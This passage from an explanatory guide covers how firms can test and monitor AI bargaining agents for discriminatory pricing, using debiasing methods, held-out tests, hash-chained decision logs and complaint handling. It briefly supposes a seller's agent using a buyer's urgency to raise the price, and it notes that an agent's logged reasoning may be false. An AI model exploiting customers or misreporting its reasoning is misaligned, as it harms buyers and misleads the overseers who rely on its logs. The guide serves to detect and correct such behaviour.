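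Some corrections for bias do transfer to new cases. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five of psychologists' techniques for reducing prejudice in people, such as taking the other person's perspective or imagining someone who contradicts the stereotype. They trained models on 500 worked examples, had them revise their own answers using the techniques, or did both. Bias fell by up to 14.8 percentage points on kinds of bias that the examples had not covered. Revision produced most of the improvement, and training alone reduced bias much less. Karvonen and Marks derived their internal correction from simple invented scenarios, and it still worked on real résumés.

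Raj and colleagues used standard bias tests made up mostly of short questions. In a negotiation, revising every message would be slower and more expensive. One of their techniques, which tells the model to look past the group and attend to the individual's circumstances, could even backfire in bargaining. A seller's agent might notice that a buyer's bicycle was stolen and that the buyer starts a new job tomorrow, and use that urgency to charge more.

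Developers should keep some tests out of the correction process. For example, a developer who has corrected a bicycle-selling agent using tests that vary the buyer's name could hold back tests that vary the buyer's dialect, use a different product, and make the agent the buyer. If the gap closes for names but not in the other tests, the agent has learned little beyond ignoring names.

### Monitoring after release

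A gap can return when the supplier updates the model, someone edits the instructions, or the firm starts selling to new customers. It can also return if the firm retrains the agent on its own recent conversations, because any unequal concessions in them become new examples to imitate.

Monitoring starts with a log of the system's decisions. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, propose recording every decision's time, type, inputs, stated reasoning and outcome. Each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so altering an entry later breaks the chain of codes. The stated reasoning may still be false even if no one has tampered with the log.

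To look for discrimination, the firm should log the same outcomes as in the paired test, along with:

- the version of the model and its instructions
- the price that the pricing part chose and the price in the message
- enquiries that got no reply
- every case in which a human stepped in, and what changed.

Conversations contain personal details, so the firm should also decide how long it really needs to keep them.

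The firm should repeat the paired test before any change of model, instructions or price limits goes live. A monthly run is sensible even if nothing seems to have changed, because a supplier may update a model without saying so. At least some of these runs should include the tests that the developer held back from the correction process.

The firm also needs to decide in advance how large a gap will trigger action. Suppose it runs 300 scripted negotiations per group each month and prices have a standard deviation of $20. Leaving aside differences between names, the 95% margin of error is then about $3.20. With the $3 tolerance used earlier, the firm might investigate any gap above $3 and switch to a posted price if the gap exceeds $6.20, because the low end of the interval would then be above the tolerance. A fair agent would trigger an investigation about one month in 15. An agent that charged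 women $7 more on average would trigger the switch within two months about 90% of the time.

The same rule should apply to buyers' expected gains, so that failed deals count. A gap in real sales should prompt an investigation but not an automatic switch, because it may come from how customers bargain. Some events, such as a single reply that mocks a buyer's name, should prompt action without waiting for statistics.

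Customers can report problems that the tests miss, but a buyer who sees only her own price has little reason to suspect discrimination. A complaint process therefore shouldn't ask her for proof. The chat should include a visible way to reach a person, and the firm should hold the current offer open while she waits so that she doesn't lose the bicycle by complaining.

Whoever handles a complaint needs the log and the authority to change the price. They can rerun the agent's offers with a different customer name or with the customer's messages in standard English, and refund the difference if the price falls. Staff may have the same biases as the sellers in the original transcripts, so a written rule for refunds is safer than letting them decide the amount. The firm should count complaints and refunds by group where it can, though few complaints from one group may only mean that its members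 don't expect to be heard.
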